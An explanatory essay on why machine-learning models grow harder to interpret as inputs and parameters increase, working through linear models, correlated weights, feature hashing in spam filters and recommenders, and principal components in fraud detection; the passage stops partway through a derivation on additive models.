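# Why learned models become harder to interpret as their inputs and size grow

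## What makes a learned model hard to read

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples instead of having a programmer write them by hand. Such a program, called a learned model, takes measured properties of a case and returns an output such as a price, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Some learned models are small enough to write on an index card. Others contain so many numbers that nobody, including the people who built them, can work out how or why a particular case led to a particular output. Researchers call this opacity, and its opposite interpretability. A person can directly follow the workings of an interpretable, or readable, model.

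Opacity matters because a model can be accurate for reasons that nobody would accept. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, since hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. The usual test of a model, its error rate on cases held back from training, would not have exposed the problem, because those cases contain the same pattern.

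Researchers disagree about why learned models are opaque. Some think any model good enough to be useful will be opaque, while others think the opacity results from engineers' avoidable choices.

### A model with two numbers

Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, starts from seven cars. For each car a table gives its heaviness in thousands of pounds and its fuel efficiency in miles per gallon. Heaviness is the input, the measured property that the model receives (much of the literature calls it a "feature"). The model is a straight line:

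$$\text{miles per gallon} = 34 - 4.6 \times \text{heaviness}$$

For a car of 4,000 pounds, the line gives 34 − 4.6 × 4, or 15.6 miles per gallon. The number −4.6 is a weight, also called a parameter, which is a number set by training that determines how strongly one quantity affects another. Training also sets the 34, which determines the height of the line. Together, the two numbers make up the decision logic, the rule that leads from input to output. Anyone can see from this rule that each extra thousand pounds lowers the predicted mileage by 4.6 miles per gallon.

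Training is the search for those numbers. In gradient descent, as Google describes it, the computer starts from random values near zero and calculates the loss, a score for how far the predictions miss. It then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. A linear model's loss has no low points above the lowest one where the procedure could get stuck, so once it settles, the engineer knows that no other line fits better by that score. Lipton pointed out in 2016 that deep neural networks offered no such guarantee. With or without that guarantee, a person can fully understand the training procedure and still not know what a particular trained model does.

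Models rarely stay this small, and the seven cars show why. One car of 3,440 pounds gets 18 miles per gallon and another of 3,430 pounds gets 16. The line predicts about 18.2 for both. Heaviness alone can't explain the difference, but engine size or horsepower might, so Google goes on to a model with five inputs, each with its own weight.

### Trees, ensembles and networks

A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of questions. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos describes a basic training procedure that finds the input that best separates the outcomes, splits the examples by it, and repeats this within each group until the group's examples all have the same outcome or no input helps separate them further. To use the tree, one follows the answers from the top down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Domingos also warns that trees trained on different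 samples of the same phenomenon often differ greatly, so a tree that is easy to read may still misrepresent the phenomenon.

An ensemble combines many models. In a random forest, hundreds of trees vote on each prediction. A person could read any one tree, but the tutorial *Interpretable machine learning* points out that following a decision would mean going through the votes and structure of all of them. Boosted trees, whose outputs are added together, are also reputed to be hard to follow. But Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that if the engineer limits each boosted tree to a single question, the result is something like an additive model, which is a sum of separate curves, one per input, that a person can plot. This takes only one setting in the training software, but the resulting model cannot represent cases in which one input changes the effect of another.

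A neural network puts intermediate quantities, called neurons, between the inputs and the output. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. Even in a shallow network, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Complexity in Machine Learning*, the weights no longer have a direct interpretation in terms of the predicted quantity. The number of weights alone makes a large network hard to read. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a language model with a trillion weights, which would take a person more than 31,000 years to read at one weight per second.

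### Ways a model grows

"Bigger" covers several changes that a designer can make separately, and they do different damage.

A model becomes harder to read as it gains inputs. Domingos describes a spam filter with one yes-or-no input for each word in the dictionary, perhaps 100,000 of them. A person can look up any weight in a linear version, but nobody can hold all 100,000 in mind. Molnar's *Scope of Interpretability*, in an earlier edition of the textbook, argues that nobody can really picture even a linear model with five inputs. The meaning of each weight also depends on which other inputs the model includes. A model of house prices may give the number of rooms a negative weight if floor area is also an input, because buyers choosing between two flats of equal size may prefer the one with fewer and larger rooms. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk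 can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Mixed inputs, which differ in kind, unit or scale, add a separate difficulty. The weight of −4.6 applies to thousands of pounds. If the input were measured in single pounds, the same model would have a weight of −0.0046, so the size of a weight doesn't indicate how important its input is unless all the inputs are on a common scale. Categories have no natural numeric value, so engineers usually turn each one into a group of yes-or-no inputs. They often cut amounts into bands too. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO does this with the age of accounts and the debt ratio. Each conversion adds a step between the real-world property and the number that a weight multiplies.

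A model can gain weights without gaining inputs. A linear model with two inputs has three trained numbers, while a network with the same two inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and one output has 10,501. Each input reaches the output through one multiplication in the linear model, but along 10,000 different routes in the network. Because the neurons are non-linear, the effect of one input also depends on the value of the other, so no single number in the network corresponds to "the effect of heaviness".

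Making a model simpler may mean processing its inputs more before they reach it. Lipton observes that deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to a person, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. The linear model's simple weights then apply to features that are hard to understand.

### The curse of dimensionality

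Extra inputs also make the data sparser, a problem unrelated to human memory. If the range of each input is divided into ten bins, one input gives ten cells, two give a hundred, and $k$ give $10^k$. If a million records are spread evenly over the cells, each cell holds a thousand records with three inputs and one with six. With nine inputs, at least 999 of every thousand cells are empty. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality. According to Domingos, with 100 yes-or-no inputs, a trillion examples cover only a fraction of about $10^{-18}$ of the possible cases.

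In an empty cell, the output depends on the form the designers gave the model, such as the assumption that a line continues straight. A person who doubts the output has no records there to check it against. Comparing it with similar cases fails too. Domingos imagines an outcome that depends on only two inputs in a data set with 98 irrelevant ones. The noise from the 98 swamps the two that matter, so the most similar past case is close to a random pick. A person can draw a reasonable boundary between the classes by eye when there are two or three inputs, but cannot visualize the data when there are a hundred.

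How much a person has to follow in a model depends on how many combinations of inputs the model treats differently, not on the $10^k$ cells that the inputs create. With six inputs, a linear model has seven numbers, while a table with a separate entry for every cell has a million. Most models fall somewhere between. Real data are also concentrated in a small part of the space, an effect Domingos calls the "blessing of non-uniformity". For example, images of handwritten digits have one input per pixel, yet they make up a tiny share of all possible images. Engineers use this in dimensionality reduction, which replaces many inputs with fewer computed ones that keep most of the information.

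### Following a model, a decision or a part

People who want to understand a model may want different things, and a model can satisfy one wish and frustrate another.

A person may want to follow the whole model. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given case without running it, by stepping through every calculation in a reasonable time. But a model can be very large and still need only a short calculation for each case. A decision tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to survey, yet each decision takes only twenty questions. Similarly, the linear spam filter has 100,000 weights, but an email with 200 different words involves only 200 of them, and a patient person could list what each word contributed. Following one decision is therefore much easier than following the whole model, and it is often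 what matters to a person whose loan application a bank has refused.

Knowing what a model's internal parts represent is different from being able to follow its calculations. Lipton uses the term "decomposability" to mean that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model whose three inputs are labelled only with code numbers fails this test, even though its arithmetic is easy. Conversely, researchers may know that the lowest layers of an image network detect edges, as Molnar mentions, but be unable to follow how the network reaches any of its decisions.

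Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Molnar would call only very short trees and linear models with very few weights "entirely interpretable", "if at all". The terminology is still unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's levels and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but still describes interpretability as "ill-defined".

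An explanation written afterwards may satisfy none of these wishes. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model explains them in words. Its designers trained the second model to match human players' explanations, so the text can sound right without describing how the first model chose.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

The best-known argument that opacity accompanies useful models is Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which identifies three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, because companies and governments hide their models to protect an advantage or to keep people from gaming them. The second is a lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code and so cannot understand a program even when it is published. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way humans reason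 and look for meaning. This mismatch remains even when an expert has full access to the model.

The causes call for different remedies. Mistral has published the weights of its trillion-weight model, which Stanciuc describes. That ends the secrecy about the weights, but the mismatch remains. A lender could keep a model secret even if any applicant would easily understand it, and would have a motive to do so, because applicants could use what they learned to look more creditworthy than they are. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay.

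Burrell argues that handling a very large number of inputs, especially mixed ones, makes code more complex. A spam filter, for example, may use information from an email's header as well as its words. Large data sets also strain memory and computing time, and the techniques engineers use to reduce that strain make models more opaque. One such technique, principal component analysis, replaces the original inputs with a smaller set of weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the data's variation as possible. Burrell grants that one can build a model whose logic is almost fully comprehensible, but argues that such a model is unlikely to be of much use and that useful models have "a degree of unavoidable complexity".

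That argument makes a modest claim, that mixed inputs or principal components make a given model harder to follow, and a strong one, that the complexity is unavoidable. Researchers can check the first claim case by case, but the second also requires showing that a readable alternative does worse at the same task, and by enough to matter. The argument also depends heavily on what "opacity" means, and philosophers have since offered stricter definitions.

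The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who advocates simple models for high-stakes decisions, argues that opacity is usually a choice, because people who make the effort can often find a readable model that predicts about as well. *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* (2019), which cites Rudin, takes the milder position that simple models were often the correct choice and still are, but can fail in real-world use.

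## Two spam filters, one with 1,899 words and one with 40 million

Burrell's case for unavoidable complexity rests partly on a model small enough to print. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, she examined a spam filter from a classroom exercise. It has one yes-or-no input for each of 1,899 words and one weight per word. To judge an email, the program adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in it, and marks the email as spam if the total exceeds a threshold:

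$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{1899}x_{1899}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. Word order has no effect. The weights fill 32 pages when printed one per line, at 60 lines to the page.

Each weight is easy to look up, but some are odd. "Our" has a weight of 0.500810, which counts strongly towards spam. "Nigeria", which many people would take as a warning sign in an email from a stranger, has a weight of −0.001861, which counts very slightly against spam. Training gives a word a large weight only if it helps separate spam from other mail beyond what the other words already contribute. "Our" presumably appears in many sales messages. "Nigeria" may have a small weight because few training emails mentioned it, or because other words already identified those emails as spam.

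Burrell tried the filter on a scam email. It caught the email, but let it through once she removed the references to money and the word "please". Nothing in the filter corresponds to an email's genre, which is how people tend to recognise spam. A person would still have recognised the scam, because removing a few words doesn't change its genre.

That decision is hard to interpret, even though all the numbers behind it are visible, because it depends on their sum. Suppose an email contains 120 of the listed words. Its score is the sum of 120 numbers, so whether "please" matters depends on how close the other 119 bring the total to the threshold. Deleting "please" can reverse the decision in one email and change nothing in another, although its weight is the same in both. Many of the 280,840 ways to delete three of the 120 words might also reverse the decision, so no particular three words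 are "the reason".

Still, a linear filter is much better than most models in this respect. To find the smallest set of deletions that would let an email through, a patient person with the printout could sort the email's words by weight and remove them from the top until the score falls below the threshold. The sorted list shows which deletions would have changed the decision, but it doesn't explain why "our" has half a point and "Nigeria" almost none. That would require the weights themselves to be meaningful, and they may not be when words tend to occur together.

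### Words that always occur together

Suppose "wire" and "transfer" appear in exactly the same training emails, and that the filter fits those emails best when the pair adds 0.6 to the score. Since the two inputs are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the output. Any split that adds up to 0.6 fits equally well:

| Weight of "wire" | Weight of "transfer" | Added to an email with both | Added to an email with only "wire" |
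|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | −5.0 |

The three filters make identical predictions on every training email, yet someone reading the weights would conclude that "wire" is mildly suspicious, very suspicious or strongly reassuring, depending on the filter. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (2025) shows that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output, so the weights lose their intended meaning. Training still reaches the lowest possible loss, but many sets of weights share it. The last column shows that the split can also matter in practice, because the score of a new email with "wire" alone depends on which weights training happened to reach.

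Real inputs rarely match perfectly, but a strong correlation has much the same effect. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the makers of the software library scikit-learn, predicts wages in a 1985 survey from education, age, work experience and other inputs. Older people usually have more experience, so the two inputs rise together. The guide refits the model 25 times, each time on a different four-fifths of the data. In some fits experience has a positive weight and age a negative one, and in others the signs are reversed. An analyst with only one of these fits could confidently report that age lowers wages, or that it raises them. When the guide drops age from the inputs, the weight of experience varies much less between fits.

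Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied the problem in physics data. One of their linear models predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using 81 inputs computed from its chemical composition. Many of the inputs are near-duplicates, such as the ordinary and the geometric mean of the same atomic property. They refitted the model on 500 random samples of 810 records each, and found that many weights varied from sample to sample by as much as their average size or more. The following formula gives the variance of a weight for a fixed set of input values:

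$$\text{Var}(w_f) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_f^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variation in the output that remains once the inputs are known, $N$ is the number of records, and $R_f^2$ measures how well the other inputs predict input $f$, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For the weighted mean of the atomic radius, the second factor was around 10,000, so estimating its weight to a given precision would take about 10,000 times as many records as if the input were unrelated to the others. That weight was also one of the largest in the model, so a reader would probably have thought the input especially important.

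With larger samples of 16,200 records each, the weights varied much less, and the model predicted new materials about as well as those it had trained on. But the weights on the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass still weren't meaningful, because they had opposite signs even though each quantity alone correlates with the output in the same direction.

The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large squared weights to the loss. In the example of "wire" and "transfer", the penalty is lowest when both words have a weight of 0.3, so training now has a single answer. In scikit-learn's analysis of the wage data, the penalty made the weights of age and experience more stable and left the predictions about as good as before. But the even split comes from the penalty, and nothing in the data justifies it. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change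 drastically with the strength of the penalty while the predictions hardly change.

A more direct remedy is to merge the two words into one input, "wire transfer", whose weight the data do determine. This is easy for one pair, and a computer can check all of the classroom filter's 1.8 million or so pairs of words for correlation. But a word may also be predictable from a combination of twenty others, which checking pairs would not reveal.

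Burrell's other example, a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, has arbitrary weights even without correlated inputs. She trained it twice on the same data, and the weights of its hidden neurons, which sit between the pixels and the output, differed each time. Different random starting values can lead to different solutions. The same solution can also look different, because swapping any two hidden neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Ten hidden neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. The network also did not divide its task into steps that a person would choose, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

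### The same sum with 40 million words

Seven years before Burrell's article, researchers, most of them at Yahoo, had built a much larger spam filter of the same mathematical form, a weighted sum. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, used 3.2 million emails collected over 14 days from 433,167 users, who labelled each email as spam or not. They trained the filter on the first ten days of email and tested it on the last four. The emails contained 40 million distinct words, so a printout of the filter with one word per line would run to about 670,000 pages.

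Most of those 40 million "words" are rare, but they contain useful evidence. Spammers misspell words on purpose, so that each variant is too rare to enter the vocabulary of a filter that drops rare words. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009), a plainer account of the same work, gives "viogra" as an example. A word list short enough to read would lose this evidence.

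The researchers also wanted a personal filter for each user, because people disagree about what spam is. For example, one person may want a newsletter that another considers junk. But most users label too few emails, if any, to train a filter of their own. The researchers therefore combined a shared filter with a personal adjustment for each user, and trained them together. This requires a weight for each word and another for each pair of user and word. With 40 million words and roughly 400,000 users, there are 16 trillion possible pairs. At four bytes each, their weights would take up 64 terabytes.

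The shared filter alone needs far less memory than the personal filters, for which memory was a real obstacle. Its 40 million weights take up 160 megabytes, and the list of words takes some hundreds of megabytes more. A server could hold both even in 2009, so saving memory was only a convenience for the shared filter.

### Feature hashing, step by step

Feature hashing, also called the hashing trick, gets rid of the word list. The engineer chooses a fixed number of slots, $m$, each with one weight. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any string of letters into a number that looks random, assigns each word to a slot. The same word always goes to the same slot, and the program needs no list to find it. A second hash function gives each word a sign, plus or minus. To process an email, the program takes each word, finds its slot, and adds or subtracts the number of times the word occurs.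 In symbols, the value in slot $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{j\,:\,h(j)=i} \xi(j)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the count of word $j$, $h(j)$ is its slot and $\xi(j)$ is its sign. The sum runs over all the words that share slot $i$.

Here is an invented example with four slots and an email that contains "cheap" twice and three other words once each:

| Word | Count | Slot | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
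| cheap | 2 | 3 | + | adds 2 to slot 3 |
| pills | 1 | 1 | − | subtracts 1 from slot 1 |
| meeting | 1 | 3 | − | subtracts 1 from slot 3 |
| invoice | 1 | 4 | + | adds 1 to slot 4 |

The filter receives the four numbers −1, 0, 1 and 1. "Cheap" and "meeting" have collided in slot 3, and a single "cheap" would also have put a 1 there. If training sets the weight of slot 3 to 0.4, each "cheap" raises the score by 0.4 and each "meeting" lowers it by 0.4. This works if "cheap" suggests spam and "meeting" suggests ordinary mail. If both suggest spam, no weight works for both words, and training produces a compromise that favours the more common one. Attenberg and colleagues compare collisions to words with two meanings, like "lie". They add that a slot with an ambiguous meaning is unlikely to get a large weight, because training takes place after hashing.

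The signs prevent collisions from pushing the result in a consistent direction. One way to measure how similar two emails are is to scale each email's word counts to length 1, multiply the counts word by word, and add up the products. Weinberger and colleagues prove that the hashed version of this measure is correct on average, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of slots. With $2^{22}$ slots, or 4,194,304, their formula implies a typical error of at most 0.0007. A spam score is also a sum over many slots, so it can remain accurate even when a single slot mixes unrelated words. This is why hashing can reduce a person's ability to read the weights much more than it reduces the filter's accuracy.

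Their stronger theorem, which limits how often large errors occur, was wrong as first published, as coauthor John Langford notes on the page *Hashing Representations for Machine Learning*. The corrected version requires that no single word make up too much of an email. With $2^{22}$ slots and a 2% chance of failure, each word's count, divided by the length of the email's vector of word counts, would have to be below 0.006 even for the loosest error margin the theorem allows. In an email of 200 different words used once each, that ratio is about 0.07 for every word. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary emails unless the program hashes each word many times, so the evidence for the filter has to come from the experiments.

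Hashing mixes the inputs at random, whereas principal component analysis fits the mixtures to the data. Its nickname, "the hashing trick", is a play on the kernel trick, which lets a model work with more dimensions without computing them.

### How crowded the slots were

With 40 million words in 4,194,304 slots, each slot holds about 9.5 words on average. If the hash function spreads the words evenly, only about one word in 14,000 has a slot to itself. The personal filters have about 3.8 million possible user-word pairs per slot.

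Most of those pairs never occur, because no user receives emails containing all 40 million words. If an average email has 200 different words, the 3.2 million emails contain at most 640 million pairs, or about 150 per slot. A table of only the pairs that occurred would have fitted into several gigabytes instead of the 64 terabytes. But Yahoo Mail and its competitors had hundreds of millions of users and billions of emails a day, so such a table would have kept growing. The hashed table takes 17 megabytes at four bytes per weight, however many users or words there are.

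The researchers measured how much spam got through when they set the threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked exactly 1% of good mail. An agreement on the data kept them from publishing absolute error rates, so they compared each filter with a shared filter of $2^{26}$ slots. The losses at the two smallest sizes come from Attenberg and colleagues:

| Slots | Words per slot | Shared filter compared with $2^{26}$ slots |
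|---|---|---|
| $2^{18}$ (262,144) | 153 | 8% worse |
| $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) | 38 | 3% worse |
| $2^{22}$ (4,194,304) | 9.5 | no measurable loss |
| $2^{26}$ (67,108,864) | 0.6 | baseline |

Weinberger and colleagues treat the baseline as equivalent to a filter without hashing because it has more slots than there are words. The two aren't strictly equivalent, since random assignment leaves many slots empty and others shared. At 0.6 words per slot, about 45% of the words still share a slot with another word. Removing the remaining collisions probably wouldn't have helped much, because going from 9.5 words per slot to 0.6 removed most collisions without improving the results.

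To add the personal filters, the program enters each word twice, once unchanged and once with the user's name attached. In Attenberg and colleagues' example, a user called Barney likes emails that mention Viagra. The filter learns that "viagra" indicates spam but "BARNEY_viagra" doesn't. The same hash function maps both strings into the same set of slots. With $2^{22}$ slots, the combined filter let through about 30% less spam than the baseline. The reduction was up to 65% for users who had labelled many emails and almost 20% for those who had labelled none.

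That last figure is surprising, because a user without labelled emails has no personal filter. Weinberger and colleagues explain that once the personal weights account for individual tastes, the shared weights better reflect what most people regard as spam. The benefit depends on having enough slots, though. Attenberg and colleagues found that in small tables the most active users gained at the expense of everyone else.

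The arithmetic for such a user is also a good illustration of opacity. For user $u$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \langle x,\, w_0 + w_u\rangle + \epsilon_d + \epsilon_i$$

The first term is the one the engineers want, the email's words multiplied by the shared weights $w_0$ and the personal weights $w_u$. $\epsilon_d$ is the distortion from collisions within the same filter, and $\epsilon_i$ is the interference from other users' weights. If the user has labelled nothing, $w_u$ is zero, but the program still looks up a personal slot for every word in the email and finds weights learned from other users' mail. An exact account of the decision would therefore include perhaps 200 contributions that have nothing to do with the user and nearly cancel out.

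### What a word list would bring back

A person can still follow a single decision when the filter uses hashing. With the email, the hash functions and the weights, they can work out each word's slot and sign, and list what each word added to the score. They don't need a word list, because the email supplies the words. Apart from the extra personal entries, this is as easy as following a decision by Burrell's filter.

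Someone who finds a large weight in slot 2,718,281 may want to know which word it belongs to, but the documentation page *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.HashingVectorizer* warns that there is no way to get from a slot number back to a word. This is a problem for people who want to see which inputs matter most. An auditor can still check suspected words one at a time, for example by hashing "Nigeria" and looking up its weight, but can't browse the filter for words that nobody thought to suspect.

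A stored word list restores most of the missing names. ELI5, a free library for inspecting models, runs a sample of documents through the hash function and labels each slot with the words that land in it, the most frequent first, together with their signs. A slot that no word in the sample reaches keeps only its number. The list can be stored on a separate machine and needn't slow the filter down. For the shared Yahoo filter, it would have taken some hundreds of megabytes, so leaving out the names was an engineering choice that would have been easy to reverse. For the personal filters, the list would have to contain pairs of users and words, which would make it much larger and also a record of what each person's mail contained.

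But no list can separate the weights of words that collided. Training had only the combined value of slot 3, so "cheap" and "meeting" never had separate weights. Unlike in the case of "wire" and "transfer", the emails did contain the evidence to tell the two words apart, but hashing discarded it. Recovering it would require the original emails and training a new filter, which would be a different model from the one that made the decisions.

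The loss is often smaller than one would expect from 9.5 words per slot. A few words make up most of any text, so one common word usually accounts for most of a slot's occurrences, and the other eight or nine are rare misspellings. The size of the vocabulary also matters. According to scikit-learn, collisions are rarely an issue for text at $2^{18}$ slots. That is true of the classroom filter, whose 1,899 words would produce about seven colliding pairs in a table of that size. With Yahoo's data, a table of the same size held 153 words per slot, and the filter let noticeably more spam through.

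Later designs save memory while keeping the names of the most important inputs. *MISSION* (Aghazadeh, Spring and colleagues, 2018) describes ordinary feature hashing as feasible "at the cost of losing the interpretability of features", and replaces it with a count-sketch, which hashes each input into several places instead of one. Two inputs may collide in one place but are unlikely to collide in most of them, so the program can estimate an important input's weight from the majority. Aghazadeh and colleagues used this method to pick out important inputs in data with billions of inputs.

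*Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (2017) applies a similar approach to linear filters. One version stores the inputs with the largest weights by name, outside the hashed table, and hashes only the rest. Storing names leaves less memory for slots, but this version was still consistently more accurate than plain hashing in tests on standard data sets, presumably because the most important inputs no longer suffered from collisions. At least for linear models, then, much of the opacity that hashing adds can be avoided without losing accuracy. The many inputs with small weights remain unnamed, however, and their combined effect on a decision can still be large.

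### Hashing in current recommendation systems

Hashing is now most common in the models that choose advertisements, posts and videos. Their inputs include the identities of the user and the item, each of which can have up to billions of possible values. The model stores a row of numbers for each value in an embedding table. Training sets these numbers, and a neural network processes them. According to *Balanced Co-Clustering of Users and Items for Embedding Table Compression* (2026), a table with 64 numbers for each of Meta's 3 billion users takes 715 gigabytes, and the tables in Baidu's advertising systems can reach 10 terabytes. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) reports that the tables in Pinterest's advertising models have about 450 million rows and need eight graphics processors.

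*Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain hashing is still the default for most models at Meta. Two users who collide share an entire row, so the model treats them as the same person for that input. A new video may also land on the row of a forgotten one and start with numbers that the model learned from something unrelated.

The remedy in the Meta paper is a second table that records which identity occupies each row. When a new identity arrives at an occupied row, the program checks the following rows, up to a set limit, and takes the first free one. It can also clear rows whose owners have been inactive for a certain time. The researchers tested this with 150 million user identities and a limit of 256 rows:

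| Rows in the table | Collision rate, plain hashing | Collision rate, with recorded identities |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| 200 million | 29.6% | 0% |
| 300 million | 21.3% | 0% |
| 500 million | 13.6% | 0% |

The rates for plain hashing match a count of only the users assigned to a row that another user already has. Counting every user who shares a row gives higher rates, about 53% of users for the table with 200 million rows.

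Meta used the method, with a table of 4 billion rows, in a model that ranks videos for about 3 billion monthly users. Predictions improved on 14 of 17 tasks and stayed level on the other three. The largest gain, 0.38% on the model's error measure, was in predicting whether a user would share a video. The method ran about as fast as existing ones. The gains were small, but engineers had already tuned the model for years. The results also show that plain hashing had made some predictions slightly worse, and that a company with enough memory can avoid collisions even at this scale.

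Other designs allow collisions but aim to make them less harmful. *DCN^2* (2025) describes a recommender that learns extra weights to reduce their effect. Zhao and colleagues mention systems that assign similar items to the same row. Each shared row then represents a kind of item that a person might be able to name, but the model may blur differences that matter.

Giving every user a separate row identifies the user each row belongs to. This is like restoring the spam filter's word list, but it helps the reader less. In the spam filter, a word and its weight together show what the word contributes to the score. A user's row contains 64 unnamed numbers, which affect the prediction only through the network that follows. As in Burrell's digit recogniser, a second training run could have produced different numbers.

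## Fraud detection on principal components

Like hashing, principal component analysis mixes a model's inputs before training, and a set of card payments shows how much this can hide. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released the data set, *creditcard*, which is now a common test for fraud detection. It covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. Two of the 30 inputs for each payment are its amount and the time since the first payment in the data. The other 28, named V1 to V28, are principal components, which are weighted sums of original inputs that the researchers kept confidential.

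Even a very simple model trained on these data can mean nothing to an outsider, partly because each component may mix many inputs and partly because nobody outside the project knows how they are mixed.

### How principal component analysis works

Suppose a bank has two inputs for each payment: its amount, and the amount that the cardholder usually spends. Big spenders make bigger payments, so the inputs rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

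The analysis usually starts by standardising each input, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. A standardised amount of 2 is then two standard deviations above the average payment. Next, the computer calculates the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how closely each pair varies together. For standardised inputs, it has ones on the diagonal and the correlations everywhere else:

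$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the inputs with the largest variance. The weights in this sum are its loadings. Their squares must add up to 1, since otherwise the computer could raise the variance without limit by making the loadings bigger. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the list of loadings, $a$, has to satisfy

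$$R\,a = \lambda a$$

Multiplying the list by the matrix must only scale it by a factor $\lambda$. Such a list is an eigenvector of the matrix, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, which here equals the variance of the component. Each later component has the largest variance possible for a sum that is uncorrelated with the earlier components.

With two inputs, anyone can check the solution by hand. The matrix turns (1, 1) into (1.8, 1.8), and (1, −1) into (0.2, −0.2). After scaling, each loading has a size of 0.707, and the components are

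$$c_1 = 0.707\,z_1 + 0.707\,z_2 \qquad c_2 = 0.707\,z_1 - 0.707\,z_2$$

where $z_1$ is the standardised amount and $z_2$ the standardised usual amount. Their variances are 1.8 and 0.2. The total is 2, so $c_1$ holds 90% of the variance and $c_2$ holds 10%. Both are easy to name. $c_1$ measures the general level of spending, and $c_2$ measures how far a payment exceeds the cardholder's habits.

Finally, the engineer keeps only the components with the largest eigenvalues. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of the total variance as a common, if subjective, target. Here, $c_1$ alone would meet that target.

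Principal components of real data can be easy to interpret. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and measures overall size, since all its loadings have the same sign. The second accounts for 16.7% and describes shape, since its loadings are negative for the three lengths and positive for the six heights and widths. But they add that with more inputs, many inputs often have sizeable loadings in the first few components, which makes those components difficult to interpret.

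### Mapping a model back to its inputs

Whether components hide a model's decision logic depends on what the model does with them. Suppose a linear model gives $c_1$ a weight of 0.6. Then

$$0.6\,c_1 = 0.6\,(0.707\,z_1 + 0.707\,z_2) = 0.424\,z_1 + 0.424\,z_2$$

The model on the right is the same model, written in terms of the original inputs. If it also gives $c_2$ a weight of −0.5, the weights become 0.071 for the amount and 0.778 for the usual amount. Someone who saw only 0.6 and −0.5 would hardly have guessed that the amount barely matters. In general, the weight of input $j$ is

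$$w_j = \sum_k \beta_k\,a_{jk}$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight of component $k$ and $a_{jk}$ is the loading of input $j$ in it. The formula is exact even if the engineer has dropped some components, because a dropped component adds nothing to the score.

Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, makes two objections to principal components. They have no units, so a doctor can't tell a patient how much an extra kilogram raises the risk of heart disease. Each input's contribution is also spread over several components, which makes it hard to determine. For a linear model, arithmetic solves both problems. The formula adds up each input's contributions across the components, and dividing the result by the input's standard deviation restores the units. If payments have a standard deviation of 250 euros, a weight of 0.424 becomes about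 0.0017 per euro.

Salih's objections are much stronger for other kinds of model. A decision tree trained on the original inputs tests one input at a time. If it instead tests whether $c_1$ is above 1, it is testing whether $z_1 + z_2$ is above 1.41, which depends on both inputs. V1 to V28 must come from at least 28 original inputs, because principal component analysis never produces more components than inputs. If there were exactly 28, a path through five tests could involve 140 loadings.

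Additive models suffer in a different way. Suppose the curve for $c_1$ is a parabola, so that the model adds $c_1^2$ to the score. In terms of the original inputs,

$$c_1^2 = 0.5\,z_1^2 + z_1 z_2 + 0.5\,z_2^2$$

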